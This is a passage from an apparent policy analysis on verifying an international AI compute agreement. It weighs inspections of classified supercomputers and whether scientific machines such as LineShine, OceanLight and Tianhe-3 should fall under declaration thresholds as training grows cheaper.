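An intelligence agency could reasonably object that the type and number of its chips are secret, because they indicate which codes it might be able to break. Limited access can also leave both sides dissatisfied if inspectors suspect that the important equipment was in a room they didn't see. Scher and Thiergart expect governments to resist inspections of data centres that run classified networks, and they recommend keeping AI chips out of sensitive military facilities. Harack and colleagues give similar advice. Following this advice would reduce disputes, but agencies that need AI for secret work can't always do so.

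The United States published El Capitan's speed and number of cores, so it has already accepted that the size of a machine used for secret work need not be secret. As a compromise, inspectors could count such a machine in the months before it moves to a classified network, without entering a secret facility. They would need a further check for later additions, since El Capitan's second HPL score used 2.7% more cores than its first.

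Of these arrangements, only managed access can test whether a declared figure is right, so it should be the aim for large secret sites. Sealed totals would be easier to negotiate and could come first. A full exemption makes sense only while the exempt machines are too small to exceed the agreement's main limit, and the 79-day figure suggests that they could already exceed a limit of 10^26 operations.

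### Whether scientific supercomputers are large enough to matter

There is a case for leaving scientific machines out of the checks. LineShine, OceanLight and Tianhe-3 together have less than 2% of the AI capacity of Colossus 2. An inspector with 18 visits a year would learn far more about a country's AI capacity by visiting its largest commercial sites. Scientific machines also have many outside users, who would notice if one training run occupied the whole computer for a year.

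The argument for including them is that training needs less and less computing power. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need a ninth as many in two years, and LineShine could train it in 1 to 2.5 months instead of 9 to 22. Scher and Thiergart also say that better methods for training across several sites could let a state combine smaller clusters, such as 20 with 5,000 chips each. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are each slightly larger than one such cluster.

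Owners of large clusters would benefit from the same algorithms, so LineShine would remain just as far behind Colossus 2. Scientific machines will therefore stay unimportant to an agreement meant mainly to stop a rival from taking the lead. But if states want to prevent anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous ability, any machine that can train one matters, and the number of such machines will grow every year.

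Some proposals would already cover LineShine. Koopmanschap and Barten list one, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, that would prohibit machines faster than 10^19 operations per second. LineShine's peak is 1.09 × 10^19 at 16 bits but 0.27 × 10^19 at 64 bits, so whether the treaty would ban it depends on which number format the limit uses.

Including scientific machines in a declaration would take little extra work, because there are few of them and most have named operators and published descriptions. The threshold should be chosen with some care, since 10,000 H100-equivalents would include LineShine but leave out OceanLight and Tianhe-3, while 5,000 would include all three. Inspectors could still start with the commercial sites and return to the scientific machines as training requires less compute.
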